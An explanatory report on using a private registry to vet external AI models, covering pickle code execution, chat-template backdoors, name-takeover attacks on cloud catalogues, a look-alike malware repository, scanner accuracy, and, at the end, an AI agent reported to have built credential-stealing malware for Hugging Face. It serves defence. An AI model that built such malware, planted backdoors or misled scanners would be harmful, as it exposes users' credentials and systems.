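# Private model registries as the single entry point for external AI models

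## Models, registries and the case for one entry point

A private model registry is an organisation's own store of AI model versions, with access control and a record of each version's status. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations start from one that somebody else trained. They often download it from a public hub, where anyone can publish models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted about two million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Some of them are malicious, and a team that downloads directly from the hub has to deal with that risk alone.

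An organisation can instead make its private registry the only entry point for external models, which are trained models made outside the organisation and usually downloaded as files. Staff fetch each model into an isolated environment, check it, approve one exact version, sign it and republish it internally. Teams may deploy only that internal copy. Whether this makes the organisation safer depends a good deal on what a model file can do.

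### What a downloaded model consists of

Most of a model's bytes are weights, the numbers that training produced. Weights need other files to run. A configuration file describes the architecture, including the number and size of the layers and how they connect. A tokenizer splits text into the units that the model takes as input and turns its output back into text. Some models also come with Python code, typically because their architecture is too new or unusual for the standard libraries, and that code runs on the user's machine when the model loads.

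A model built for conversation also needs a chat template, a small program that runs on every request and arranges the messages, instructions and any tool descriptions in the exact format used in training. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post by NobodyWho, which makes software for running models locally. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered template can change a model's behaviour while every weight stays the same. For security purposes, "the model" therefore has to mean the whole bundle, including the template.

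How the parts travel depends on the file format, and three formats matter most here.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, long used it by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate model files use this to reconstruct their tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, but an attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs a system command. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes an example in which the attacker cannot put a new function inside the file, but can store a line of Python as text and have the file call the built-in function that executes it. The line runs when the victim loads the file, which still returns the expected data. Python's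 *pickle* documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

Pickle files are still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle file and 21% offered nothing else, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. The mix may have shifted since. PyTorch has added a restricted loader, on by default since late 2024, which permits only a short list of functions. But among 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% held at least one model the restricted loader would reject, and some libraries switch the restriction off to keep their own models working. An organisation that bans pickle or requires the restricted loader will therefore turn away some harmless models that its teams want.

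Hugging Face designed the safetensors format as a replacement. Its *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is plain structured text (JSON). The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, plus optional metadata in which every value must be a text string. Everything after the header is raw numbers, and the file contains no instructions to carry out. The numbers must fill the rest of the file without gaps, a rule meant to prevent files that are valid in two formats at once. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that safetensors was the hub's default format by April 2026.

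Even a model format that holds no executable code needs sound software to read it. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) audited the safetensors library and found that the reader did not check tensor positions against the total size of the data, and that a tool for converting PyTorch files could run arbitrary code. Conversion carries this risk because turning a pickle into a safer format usually means loading the pickle first, which can run code inside it. A safetensors file also holds only tensors and metadata, so checking it does not cover the configuration, tokenizer and template, which are stored in separate files.

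GGUF puts nearly everything in one file, though models that handle images or sound usually need a second. Under the specification from ggml, the software project behind the format, a file contains a block of named metadata fields followed by the tensors. The metadata can hold both the tokenizer and the chat template. GGUF is popular for quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, across roughly 180,000 repositories. Developers mostly release full-precision weights, and volunteers make the GGUF versions, so the person who chose the template in a given file may have no connection to the people who trained the model. Loading a GGUF file does not run code as loading a pickle can, but the template runs at every request. In a properly confined engine, the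 template can only produce text for the model to read.

### Digests, tags, signatures and container images

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes by a public function such as SHA-256. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing even one bit gives a different one. A model made of several files needs a digest for each, or one digest over a list that names them all.

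A tag is a readable label, such as "approved" or "v2", that points to a version. People like tags because digests are hard to remember. But anyone with the right permission can move a tag to another version, so a deployment that uses "approved" gets whichever version the tag points to at the time.

A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a private key vouched for a file's exact content, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It does not show that the file is harmless, as Hugging Face notes about signed uploads to its own hub. Digests have the same limit, because a malicious model that arrives intact matches the digest its publisher announced.

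A container image packages an application with the libraries and settings it needs. It is stored as layers, along with a list of their digests. Much of the tooling for digests, tags and signing was developed for container images, and some model tools reuse it. For example, Ollama, a program for running models locally, stores a model as layers in the standard container format.

### Five things people call a registry

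On a public hub, the publisher decides what to upload. The hub may scan files, but whoever downloads a file decides whether to trust it.

A cloud catalogue is a cloud provider's list of models that customers can deploy on its service. The provider decides which models it lists, and the customer may never handle the model files.

A caching proxy is a server that fetches a model from a public hub when someone requests it, keeps a copy and may apply rules. *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, a page by the package storage vendor Cloudsmith, describes a typical rule that refuses any model Hugging Face's own scan did not mark as safe. The rule is applied automatically at the time of the request, without anyone in the organisation having looked at the model or agreed to its use.

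Each model version in a private registry was put there by someone in the organisation and has a history. The data-platform company Cloudera (2020), in documentation last revised in January 2026, describes a registry that imports models from Hugging Face and NVIDIA's catalogue, keeps successive versions, and records who created each model and when. Cloudera's deployment service then runs models from that registry. This kind of software is suitable for a single entry point, but having it does not create one. In Cloudera's examples, a version's status is "registering" or "ready", which appears to describe import progress, not a security decision. A single request can also change a version's labels.

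Many data science teams use "model registry" to mean a tool that tracks their own training runs, including which data and settings produced each model, how well it scored, and which version is in production. MLflow is a widely used open-source example, and Cloudera builds on it. Such a tool can work well without holding any external models, and a company that reports having a model registry may mean only this kind of tool.

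### The steps in order

Organisations differ in the details, but the full pattern runs as follows.

1. Request. A team names the model, the exact version and the purpose.
2. Fetch. A dedicated service downloads that version and records the digest of every file.
3. Quarantine. The files wait in isolated storage, unavailable to users.
4. Scan. Tools inspect the files for code or hidden content, normally without running them.
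5. Test. Staff run the model in a confined environment and measure how it behaves. They may look for a backdoor, meaning behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when a trigger is present.
6. Approve. A responsible person, or a rule that such a person wrote, records that this exact version may serve the stated purposes.
7. Sign. The organisation signs the digests. It can add attestations, which are signed statements about an artefact, for example that a named scan ran on a given digest.
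8. Republish. The approved copy goes into the private registry under an internal name.
9. Verify at deployment. An admission check refuses any model that lacks the required digest, signature or attestation.

The digest should be computed when the model is fetched, because every later decision has to apply to the same bytes. If an engineer converts a pickle file to safetensors, or quantizes a model to save memory, the result has a new digest, and the earlier tests were run on a different file. Conversion therefore has to happen in quarantine, before scanning and testing, or the converted model needs its own approval. A new version from the original publisher also has to go through the process from the start.

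### What eight national agencies advise

Governments have begun to recommend part of this approach. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025). Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined a revised edition in March 2026. In that edition, the Directorate and its partners tell organisations to maintain a registry of "specific model versions that have been verified, tested, and approved for use", and to verify and test each new version before approving it.

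The advice on registries is brief and seems to be new in the revision, since the chapter on models in the October text has no equivalent. The Australian Signals Directorate left it out of the list of significant changes issued with the new edition, but highlighted new advice on quarantining data. Under that advice, organisations should hold external datasets on isolated systems and test them before letting them in. For models, the agencies ask for validation "at the point of retrieval" and recommend formats that cannot execute code. They also warn that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify, and that checksums do not reveal changes made before publication.

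The agencies do not say that the registry must be the only route. An organisation could follow the guidance fully with a well-kept list of approved versions while its teams continued to download models from the hub. Closing the other routes therefore needs a separate justification.

### The argument and its premises

The conclusion is that fewer harmful models reach deployment through a single registry than if each team fetched its own. It rests on four premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

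Coverage is the premise that every external model in deployment came through the registry. A single forgotten route makes it false. A developer may copy a model from a laptop to a server, or an application may download its model from the hub each time it starts. A model is harder to spot when it is inside something else, such as a container image or a commercial product bought through ordinary purchasing.

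Detection is the premise that the registry's checks stop a worthwhile share of harmful models without burdening teams too much. It fails if the scanners miss most malicious files, if testers cannot find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, or if the checks catch only what teams would have caught anyway. The caching proxy that applies Hugging Face's verdict is a borderline case, because it adds enforcement but no new inspection. The premise can also fail if the checks are too slow or raise too many false alarms. Cloudera says importing a 70-gigabyte model takes about an hour, which few teams would mind. But if review takes several weeks, or a scanner flags half of all harmless models, people will look for a way around the registry, which reduces coverage as well.

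The identity premise is that the deployed model is byte-for-byte identical to the one the reviewers approved. This premise fails if someone moves a tag, if the digest covers the weights but not the template, or if the serving program fetches a missing file from the hub without reporting it. An admission check that only logs a warning does not enforce the premise, which then depends on people following the rules.

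Custody is the premise that the registry is harder to compromise than the sources it replaces. An attacker can make this premise false by stealing an administrator's password or the signing key, or by using a malicious file to take over the scanning machine, if that machine can also write to the approved store. A small internal team may not defend its registry better than a large hub defends its own systems, and a successful attack on the registry can reach every team at once through files that carry the organisation's signature.

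A little algebra shows how the premises combine. Let H be the number of harmful deployments a year if nobody checked anything, including those caused by tampering on the hub. Suppose that teams working alone would stop a share d₀ of them. With a registry, a share c of the H goes through its checks, which stop a share d, while the teams that bypass it still stop d₀ of the remainder. Let S be the number of additional harmful deployments that arise because someone swapped a model after approval or subverted the registry itself. The number of harmful deployments that the registry prevents is then

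H × c × (d − d₀) − S.

Coverage is c, detection is the gap between d and d₀, and failures of identity and custody both count towards S. In an invented example, an organisation faces 20 harmful deployments a year, the registry covers 90% of them, and its checks stop 60% where teams alone would stop 20%. The registry then prevents about seven harmful deployments a year. If a single subverted model in the registry reached eight deployments, the organisation would have done slightly better without the registry.

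The formula is crude, and it can overstate the registry's effectiveness if the organisation measures c by counting all its models. That measure is accurate only if harmful models are as likely as harmless ones to go through the checks. They may well be less likely to, because a team in a hurry is more likely both to bypass the registry and to choose a model carelessly, and an attacker who knows about the registry will look for a way around it.

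## What public hubs, cloud catalogues and private registries check

A private registry is most useful when its models come from sources that do little checking of their own. A hub or catalogue that filters its models well raises d₀, the share of harmful models that an organisation would avoid without a registry. Hubs and catalogues vary widely in how much they filter, and labels such as "verified" are a poor guide because they often refer to something other than security.

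### Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans the files people upload, but a listing there is not evidence that the publisher is honest or the model is safe. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file each time somebody changes a repository, the folder that holds a model and its history. Other scans look for dangerous pickle files and for secrets, such as passwords, that a publisher left in by mistake.

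Security companies add their own scan results to the Hugging Face hub. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is not always malicious. Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits in pickle files and in files from Keras, a library for building models. VirusTotal began showing its verdicts on the hub in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

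If a scanner marks a file unsafe, Hugging Face displays a warning and leaves the decision to the user. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. When an application downloads a model by script, nobody sees the page, so the warning helps only if someone has written code to read the scan result. The "JFrog Certified" checkmark, reported in DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025), also reflects one company's scan of the files.

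Scans also do not establish who the publisher is. In May 2025 a contributor to the Debian operating system noticed that Hugging Face had an organisation called "debian". In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) worked out that its holder had not linked it to Debian's internet domain. Hugging Face transferred the name when Kastner asked. Until then, users of the hub had no assurance that Debian was behind the organisation.

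### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Model Garden is Google's catalogue on Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud scans models from its featured partners to confirm that they are authentic, but relies on Hugging Face and its partners to scan Hugging Face models. Google blocks models that those scans find unsafe. If a model is suspicious or could run code from outside, Model Garden shows a notice, but customers can still deploy it.

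According to Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models*, Google automatically adds the latest and most popular models from Hugging Face to Model Garden. It consults Hugging Face's malware scanner every day and removes any model the scanner flags. The label "Supported by Vertex AI" means that a model has passed a deployment test. Google doesn't guarantee that the model is free of malicious code and recommends that customers do their own security checks. Some models also have "verified" deployment settings. According to Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden*, these settings are the machine type, accelerator chip and container image, so "verified" refers to whether the model will run.

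Checks have differed between parts of Microsoft's catalogue, which was formerly in Azure AI Foundry and is now in Microsoft Foundry. In 2024 Dang, a vice president at the AI security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote the announcement that HiddenLayer would scan open models before they joined Microsoft's own curated collection. HiddenLayer did not scan models that customers imported directly from Hugging Face.

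By March 2025 Microsoft said it ran these scans on its "highest-visibility models". They look for malware, known vulnerabilities, tampering and backdoors, by which Microsoft means signs such as unexpected code execution or network calls rather than behaviour hidden in the weights. For a few very prominent models, including DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and attack the system. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still described malware scanning as a service for high-visibility models. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog* warns that some models in the catalogue have not been scanned.

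A mark on the model card, the page describing the model, shows which models Microsoft has scanned. A missing mark is harder to interpret. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog* (Ng, 2025), a Microsoft employee asked on the company's public forum whether an unmarked model was unsafe, and whether Azure stored a copy of the model or downloaded it from the original source at deployment.

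Amazon's equivalent is SageMaker JumpStart. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, says that it stores JumpStart's open-weight models on its own infrastructure, and AWS's *Explore the latest foundation models* adds that the company brings in and maintains third-party models. Changes to the original publisher's account do not alter the copy on Amazon's servers. But storing a model there does not show that it has passed a malware scan, so customers who need that assurance should ask AWS which checks the model has passed. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, so that customers can confirm where the files came from.

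### What happened when researchers took over abandoned names

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports the most direct test of these catalogues. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned publisher names on Hugging Face, uploaded their own files under the old model names, and got both Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry to deploy them.

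The attack exploits how developers refer to models. A Hugging Face model is identified by its author's name and its own name, and developers put this identifier directly into their code. When an author deleted their account, Hugging Face let anyone register the author's name again. The new owner could then create a model with the same identifier as the old one, and every program that still used that identifier would receive the new files.

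There are two ways for a name to become available, and they look very different to users.

If the author deletes the account, the model disappears, requests for it return a 404 error, and applications that need it stop working. Somebody will probably notice and look for a replacement, but an application that rarely downloads the model could keep referring to it for months. If an attacker then recreates the account and model under the same names, the application will download the attacker's model and start working again.

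If the author first transfers the model to another account, the hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one with the code 307. Applications continue to work, so their developers have no reason to change anything. If the author then deletes the old account, an attacker can register it and upload a model under the old name. The hub stops redirecting and serves the attacker's model. This case is more dangerous because there may be no interruption. It can easily arise after a company takeover, when the buyer moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. As on Hugging Face, redirects on GitHub stop working if someone reuses the old name, according to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*.

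For the test on Vertex AI, Saraf and Balassiano checked whether the author's account still existed for each Hugging Face model that Google offered for deployment. Several accounts did not, although Google still listed their models as verified. The researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker's computer and accepts commands. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to its container, which had limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained whatever permissions the customer's deployment had. Those permissions could give an attacker initial access to the customer's Azure environment.

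Google's verification failed because it applied to a model's name. Someone at Google, or an automated test, had established that a model with that name would run on Vertex AI, but that check could not cover files created later under the same name.

Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Kaggle, Google's data science site, offered several vulnerable models too. A user of a downstream catalogue can therefore receive a substituted model without contacting Hugging Face.

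The study demonstrates a weakness but records no attacks by criminals. It reports "several" models in each catalogue and "thousands" of projects, but not what share of the total these are or how many people use them. Palo Alto Networks also sells services that address the problem. The takeovers are still hard to dispute, because they worked on two of the largest cloud platforms.

### What the companies have changed

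The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google then started scanning daily for orphaned models, whose author no longer exists on the hub. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers cannot deploy them through Vertex AI.

This closes most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. An attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion might do so between two scans, and the next scan would find an author in place. Whether that works depends on whether Google also compares the author's identity with the one it saw before, which the published description does not cover. A daily check for orphans also does not protect against an attacker who has stolen a publisher's account.

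Microsoft made a deeper change, though it may have had other motives. As early as May 2025, before Unit 42 published, Microsoft (2025) planned to host certain Hugging Face models on Azure so that customers could deploy them without connecting to the hub. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) introduced a service for running open models. Hugging Face (2026) described how models are added to it. Microsoft checks each model's licence and looks for custom code that would run when the model loads. It fixes or excludes models that need such code, and it accepts only safetensors weights. It then downloads the weights from Hugging Face once, stores them in Azure, and tests each combination of model, serving software and chip. The collection was still in preview in July 2026.

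A change of ownership on the hub cannot alter weights already in Azure's storage, so an attacker's remaining opportunity is during import. Microsoft validates the downloaded weights against the model card, but whoever controls the model's name on the hub also writes the card, so this check would not necessarily expose a substitute. The ban on unreviewed code and the restriction to safetensors would probably have stopped a reverse shell like the one in the study, but they would not stop weights with a backdoor.

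The new arrangement may not cover everything in the catalogue either. Some publishers require people to request access to their models, and Microsoft says Foundry downloads these models to the customer's deployment using the customer's own Hugging Face credentials. Customers may want to ask which route a particular model takes.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face now prevents people from registering abandoned names. Its *Repository Settings* explains who may transfer a repository and to whom, but not what happens to the old name afterwards. Saraf and Balassiano reported in September 2025 that the risk still existed. It is safest to assume that someone else can take over a name on the hub.

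### Look-alike publishers

An attacker can imitate a model by using a similar name, without taking over the original. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer found an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which it describes in detail in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

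The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation, but changed the instructions so that users would download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output to look like a genuine loader, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows machines, this eventually installed malware that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could change the command at any time without touching the repository. Because the malware was never stored there, a scan of the repository's files could have flagged the script but not the malware.

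In under 18 hours the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people the attackers reached. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

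Attackers who buy popularity on Hugging Face could also improve a model's chances of entering cloud catalogues, because Google automatically adds popular models from the hub and Microsoft picks candidates partly from what is trending. There is no sign that either company listed the fake model, and Microsoft's screening for custom code would probably have rejected it.

A private registry could stop a fake like this when a team requests the model. A reviewer can find the right account without special tools by following the link to the hub from OpenAI's own website instead of relying on search results. This protection is lost if developers can still download from the hub to their laptops, because in this attack the harm came from running a script on the laptop, well before any deployment.

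### What registry software includes

An organisation that decides to run its own registry has to find out which checks come with the software.

MLflow and Kubeflow's model registry, both open source, mainly keep records. Kubeflow's registry holds descriptions and pointers to files stored elsewhere. Neither scans for malware, and the organisation has to add scanning, approval rules and isolated storage itself. Harbor, an open-source registry for container images, can run a vulnerability scanner, but such scanners look for known flaws in packaged software and are not designed to assess model weights.

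Commercial products include more, often as separate components. JFrog's storage product, Artifactory, can hold an organisation's own models and act as a caching proxy for Hugging Face. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* lists scanning for malicious models and licence problems as a feature of Xray, another JFrog product. A third product, JFrog Curation, is the gateway that limits teams to approved models. A company that has bought only Artifactory may have a proxy that passes on any model developers request.

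Cloudsmith's product can also store models and fetch them from the hub. It reads the model card and the file formats, but customers have to write the rules that use this information. Cloudsmith's *Hugging Face Registry* gives typical examples, such as blocking pickle files, accepting only certain licences, and allowing only approved publishers. Both companies let developers keep their usual commands and change only the address the commands connect to. Developers are less likely to bypass the registry if they barely notice it.

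Microsoft scans models that customers keep in their own Azure registries. Microsoft's *AI model security* describes a preview version that looks for malware, unsafe operations and exposed secrets. The scanner runs weekly, and developers can also start a scan when they build or release software. It cannot handle files over 10 gigabytes, which excludes many large models in the single-file GGUF format. It also does not support registries that customers have closed off with Azure's private network connections, as the most security-conscious customers are likely to have done.

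### Following a name or keeping a copy

A caching proxy keeps its own copies of models, but this often does not protect against the naming problem. When an application requests a model by name without giving a version, JFrog's proxy saves the latest version from the hub, with the time of the download. In Cloudsmith's product, a label such as "main" points to a commit, which is one saved state of the repository, and each commit becomes a version that nobody can alter. If an attacker has taken over the name, the proxy will store the attacker's version because it is the latest.

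A rule that allows only approved publishers has the same weakness, because it normally identifies publishers by name. Anyone who re-registers an approved publisher's name also gets its approval.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers name an exact commit. The commit's identifier is computed from its contents, so if an attacker recreates the repository with different files, the identifiers will differ and the request will fail. This prevents the substitution, but the application may still have no model to load. For sensitive systems, the researchers advise scanning and verifying the model, then copying it to trusted storage.

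The table shows how each arrangement should behave in the two situations from the study.

| How the application requests the model | The author deletes the account | Someone else registers the name and uploads a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| From the hub, by name | The download fails | The application gets the substitute |
| Through a proxy, by name | The application may get a cached copy | The application gets the substitute once the proxy fetches the latest version |
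| From the hub or a proxy, by commit | The download fails unless a proxy has a cached copy | The download fails unless a proxy has a cached copy of the original |
| From a private registry, by the digest of a reviewed copy | The application gets the approved copy | The application gets the approved copy |

A server also starts faster from a stored copy and does not depend on the hub being available. Microsoft compared ways of delivering a model with about 36 gigabytes of weights. In one, the server downloaded the weights from Hugging Face over the public internet every time it started, while an expensive processor sat idle. In another, engineers stored each version once in Azure storage, at a permanent address.

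A private registry protects a model only after the model has been copied into it. If the name had already passed to a different owner, or the team chose a look-alike, the registry will preserve the wrong model. Reviewers therefore need to confirm the publisher's identity at the first import and at every update. Stored copies can also remain in use after a problem is discovered. Google drops a model from its gallery when Hugging Face's scanner flags it, but an earlier copy stays in the private registry until someone there rescans it or learns of the problem.

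### A provider's catalogue or one's own registry

For many organisations, a provider such as Microsoft or Google is probably better at checking models than they are. Microsoft can pay specialists to examine a prominent model in depth, it tests thousands of models on several kinds of hardware, and it patches the serving software without customers having to do anything. A company with two security engineers cannot match that. If its own registry ran the same scanners on the same files, the company would also repeat much of the provider's work, and d would stay close to d₀.

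However, each provider sets its own criteria. Google mostly selects for popularity and compatibility. Microsoft reviews licences against its policy for distributing models, which may have little to do with whether a hospital should use a given model. Neither company knows what a customer will connect the model to. Microsoft warns that "no scans can detect all malicious action" and tells customers to rely above all on their own judgement of the model's maker.

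Customers also give up control over timing. In March 2026 AWS removed some models from the JumpStart catalogue. Existing deployments continued to work, but a team planning a new one would have had to get the model elsewhere. Microsoft's new service automatically updates the serving software on running deployments. This helps fix security flaws, but it means the software can change after a customer has tested it. Hugging Face's sample code for the service fixes the weights by requesting version 1 of a model, but it requests the "latest" deployment template, so settings such as how the software interprets the model's tool calls can change.

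Google and Microsoft both let administrators restrict which catalogue models people can deploy, so an organisation can review a handful and block the rest. This costs much less than running a registry. It controls the choice of model, but whether it also fixes the exact files depends on the provider. A permitted name that leads to Azure's stored copy is much safer than one that leads back to the hub. Where the catalogue allows downloads, an organisation can also take a model that Microsoft has already screened and put that copy through its own registry. It then benefits from Microsoft's scanning and still decides when the deployed version changes.

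## Scanning model files for code and hidden content

Hubs, cloud providers and registry products all rely on static scanning, which inspects a file without running it. The better scanners catch nearly all the malicious pickle files that researchers have tried on them, though some also flag a large share of harmless models. Scanning offers much less protection against the other files that come with a model, which attackers on Hugging Face were using in November 2026.

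### How a scanner reads a pickle file

The instructions in a pickle file can call functions, and a static scanner tries to identify those functions before anyone loads the file. It must first find the instructions, which machine learning libraries often pack inside an archive such as a ZIP file. It then reads the instructions one at a time without running them, notes every function the file would import or call, and compares these functions with a list.

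*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-source scanners that use lists in different ways. ModelScan relies mainly on a forbidden list and flags a file that uses anything on it. Fickling has an allowed list and flags a file that uses anything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. PyTorch's restricted loader also has an allowed list, but applies it while the file is loading.

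### Why both kinds of list make mistakes

Whoever writes a list of forbidden functions has to anticipate every dangerous one, and Python and its libraries contain a very large number of functions. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious models and it missed nine, including five that used functions that were not on its list. ModelTracer, which loads a file and monitors what it does, missed 40, partly because its designers did not count reading and writing files as suspicious. In published studies, researchers have also deliberately got malicious files past leading scanners.

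An allowed list has the opposite problem of rejecting harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 84 malicious models, but it also rejected 95 of 252 harmless ones. It rejected every harmless model from four of the sixteen libraries tested: flair (text), PyAnnote (speech), and two versions of YOLO (object detection in images). Every harmless model from the other twelve loaded. A company that mainly uses text-search models might never notice the restriction, but a team working on object detection would probably run into it right away.

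Both kinds of list identify functions only by name. For example, the common Python function getattr fetches a named part of an object. YOLO models, a very popular family, use it to reconnect their detection layer, but attackers can use it too. Permitting getattr may therefore let in an attack, while forbidding it makes the registry reject YOLO models.

### PickleBall and DITTO

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowed list for each library. It analyses the library's source code, starting from the type of model the user expects, and works out which objects such a model can contain and which functions Python needs to restore them. This took a median of 14 seconds per library. The lists let a file refer to about 770 to 1,800 functions and types, but call at most 64 functions.

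PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. When a file refers to something not on the list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps because many files contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser settings, that aren't needed to run the model.

In the test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader). Of the 51 harmless models it rejected, 44 were YOLO models. For the twelve libraries that PyTorch's loader already handled, PickleBall did slightly worse, rejecting two models that PyTorch accepted. It also needed manual changes to the source code of five libraries. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

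DITTO, the scanner from Qin and colleagues, examines how a file uses each function. It lets the normal library locate the pickle instructions, then intercepts them before they run. It records what each instruction would do, using symbols in place of the results of any sensitive step. It then discards the routine steps and uses a language model to classify the rest as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. For one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept only two, the import of a function that runs text as code and the call to that function.

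Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and the three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Most of the malicious models came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues had used, excluding one that turned out to be harmless.

| Scanner | Files it could process | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
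| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files the scanner could process, and the older scanners could not process some malicious files. A registry can therefore safely rely on PickleScan's perfect score only if it rejects any file whose scan does not finish. Fickling flags nearly everything because its default list permits little beyond a few basic Python types.

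DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In about a third of its false alarms, the default model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the one attempt that Qin and colleagues describe, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might work. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, which hardly matters for a registry that imports a few models a day.

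Both studies drew most of their malicious files from models that earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face, so the detection rates they report are more reliable for familiar attacks than for new ones.

Pickle seems to be in decline. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, compared with the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found among all popular repositories in March 2025. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because old models can stay popular for years. But a ban on pickle would probably affect few of the new models that teams ask for.

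The same survey gives reason to doubt Hugging Face's labels. Of the 9,544 pickle files it found, Hugging Face had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the other 685 had no valid result. The researchers inspected the "unsafe" and unlabelled files by hand and found nothing malicious, so every "unsafe" label was a false alarm. A caching proxy that admitted only files marked "safe" would have refused 39% of the total, though some of the "caution" files, which the researchers did not inspect by hand, may have warranted refusal.

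### What developers do about flagged models

A registry's scanner is useful because developers do not reliably avoid flagged models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in code on GitHub, across 5,040 repositories. On Hugging Face, 1,239 public demonstration apps also referred to the flagged models, and people had built 419 new models from them.

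These numbers overstate the danger, because a flag does not prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model with the most derivatives was Ultralytics/YOLO11. All three older scanners flagged it, and Qin and colleagues list it as a false alarm. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was a tiny model from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automated tests.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, and found no recurring pattern of developers checking a model's digest or origin before loading it. In 261 places, the code left out or switched off a safeguard that the library offered. In another 272, it used a loading function with no such safeguard.

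This suggests that d₀, the share of harmful models that teams would stop on their own, is low in open-source projects. It may be higher in companies that review code and restrict downloads, and some of the projects look like student work or experiments. Even so, a registry that only checks digests and enforces the restricted loader would add two protections that most of these developers did not use.

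### Code outside the weights

A team that avoids pickle files can still download malicious code. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 used a Python script to attack users, so the format of its weights was irrelevant. A repository with safe weights may also contain an unsafe copy, because publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, as Kellas and colleagues note. A registry should therefore import only the files it needs.

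ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026 that researchers at JFrog uncovered. A new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Instead of weights, its files contained a program that stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the computer where it had been made and sent the stolen data to Hugging Face. The data showed that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent designed to attack computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The stolen data also included ARTEX's own API key and database password, which were now public. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

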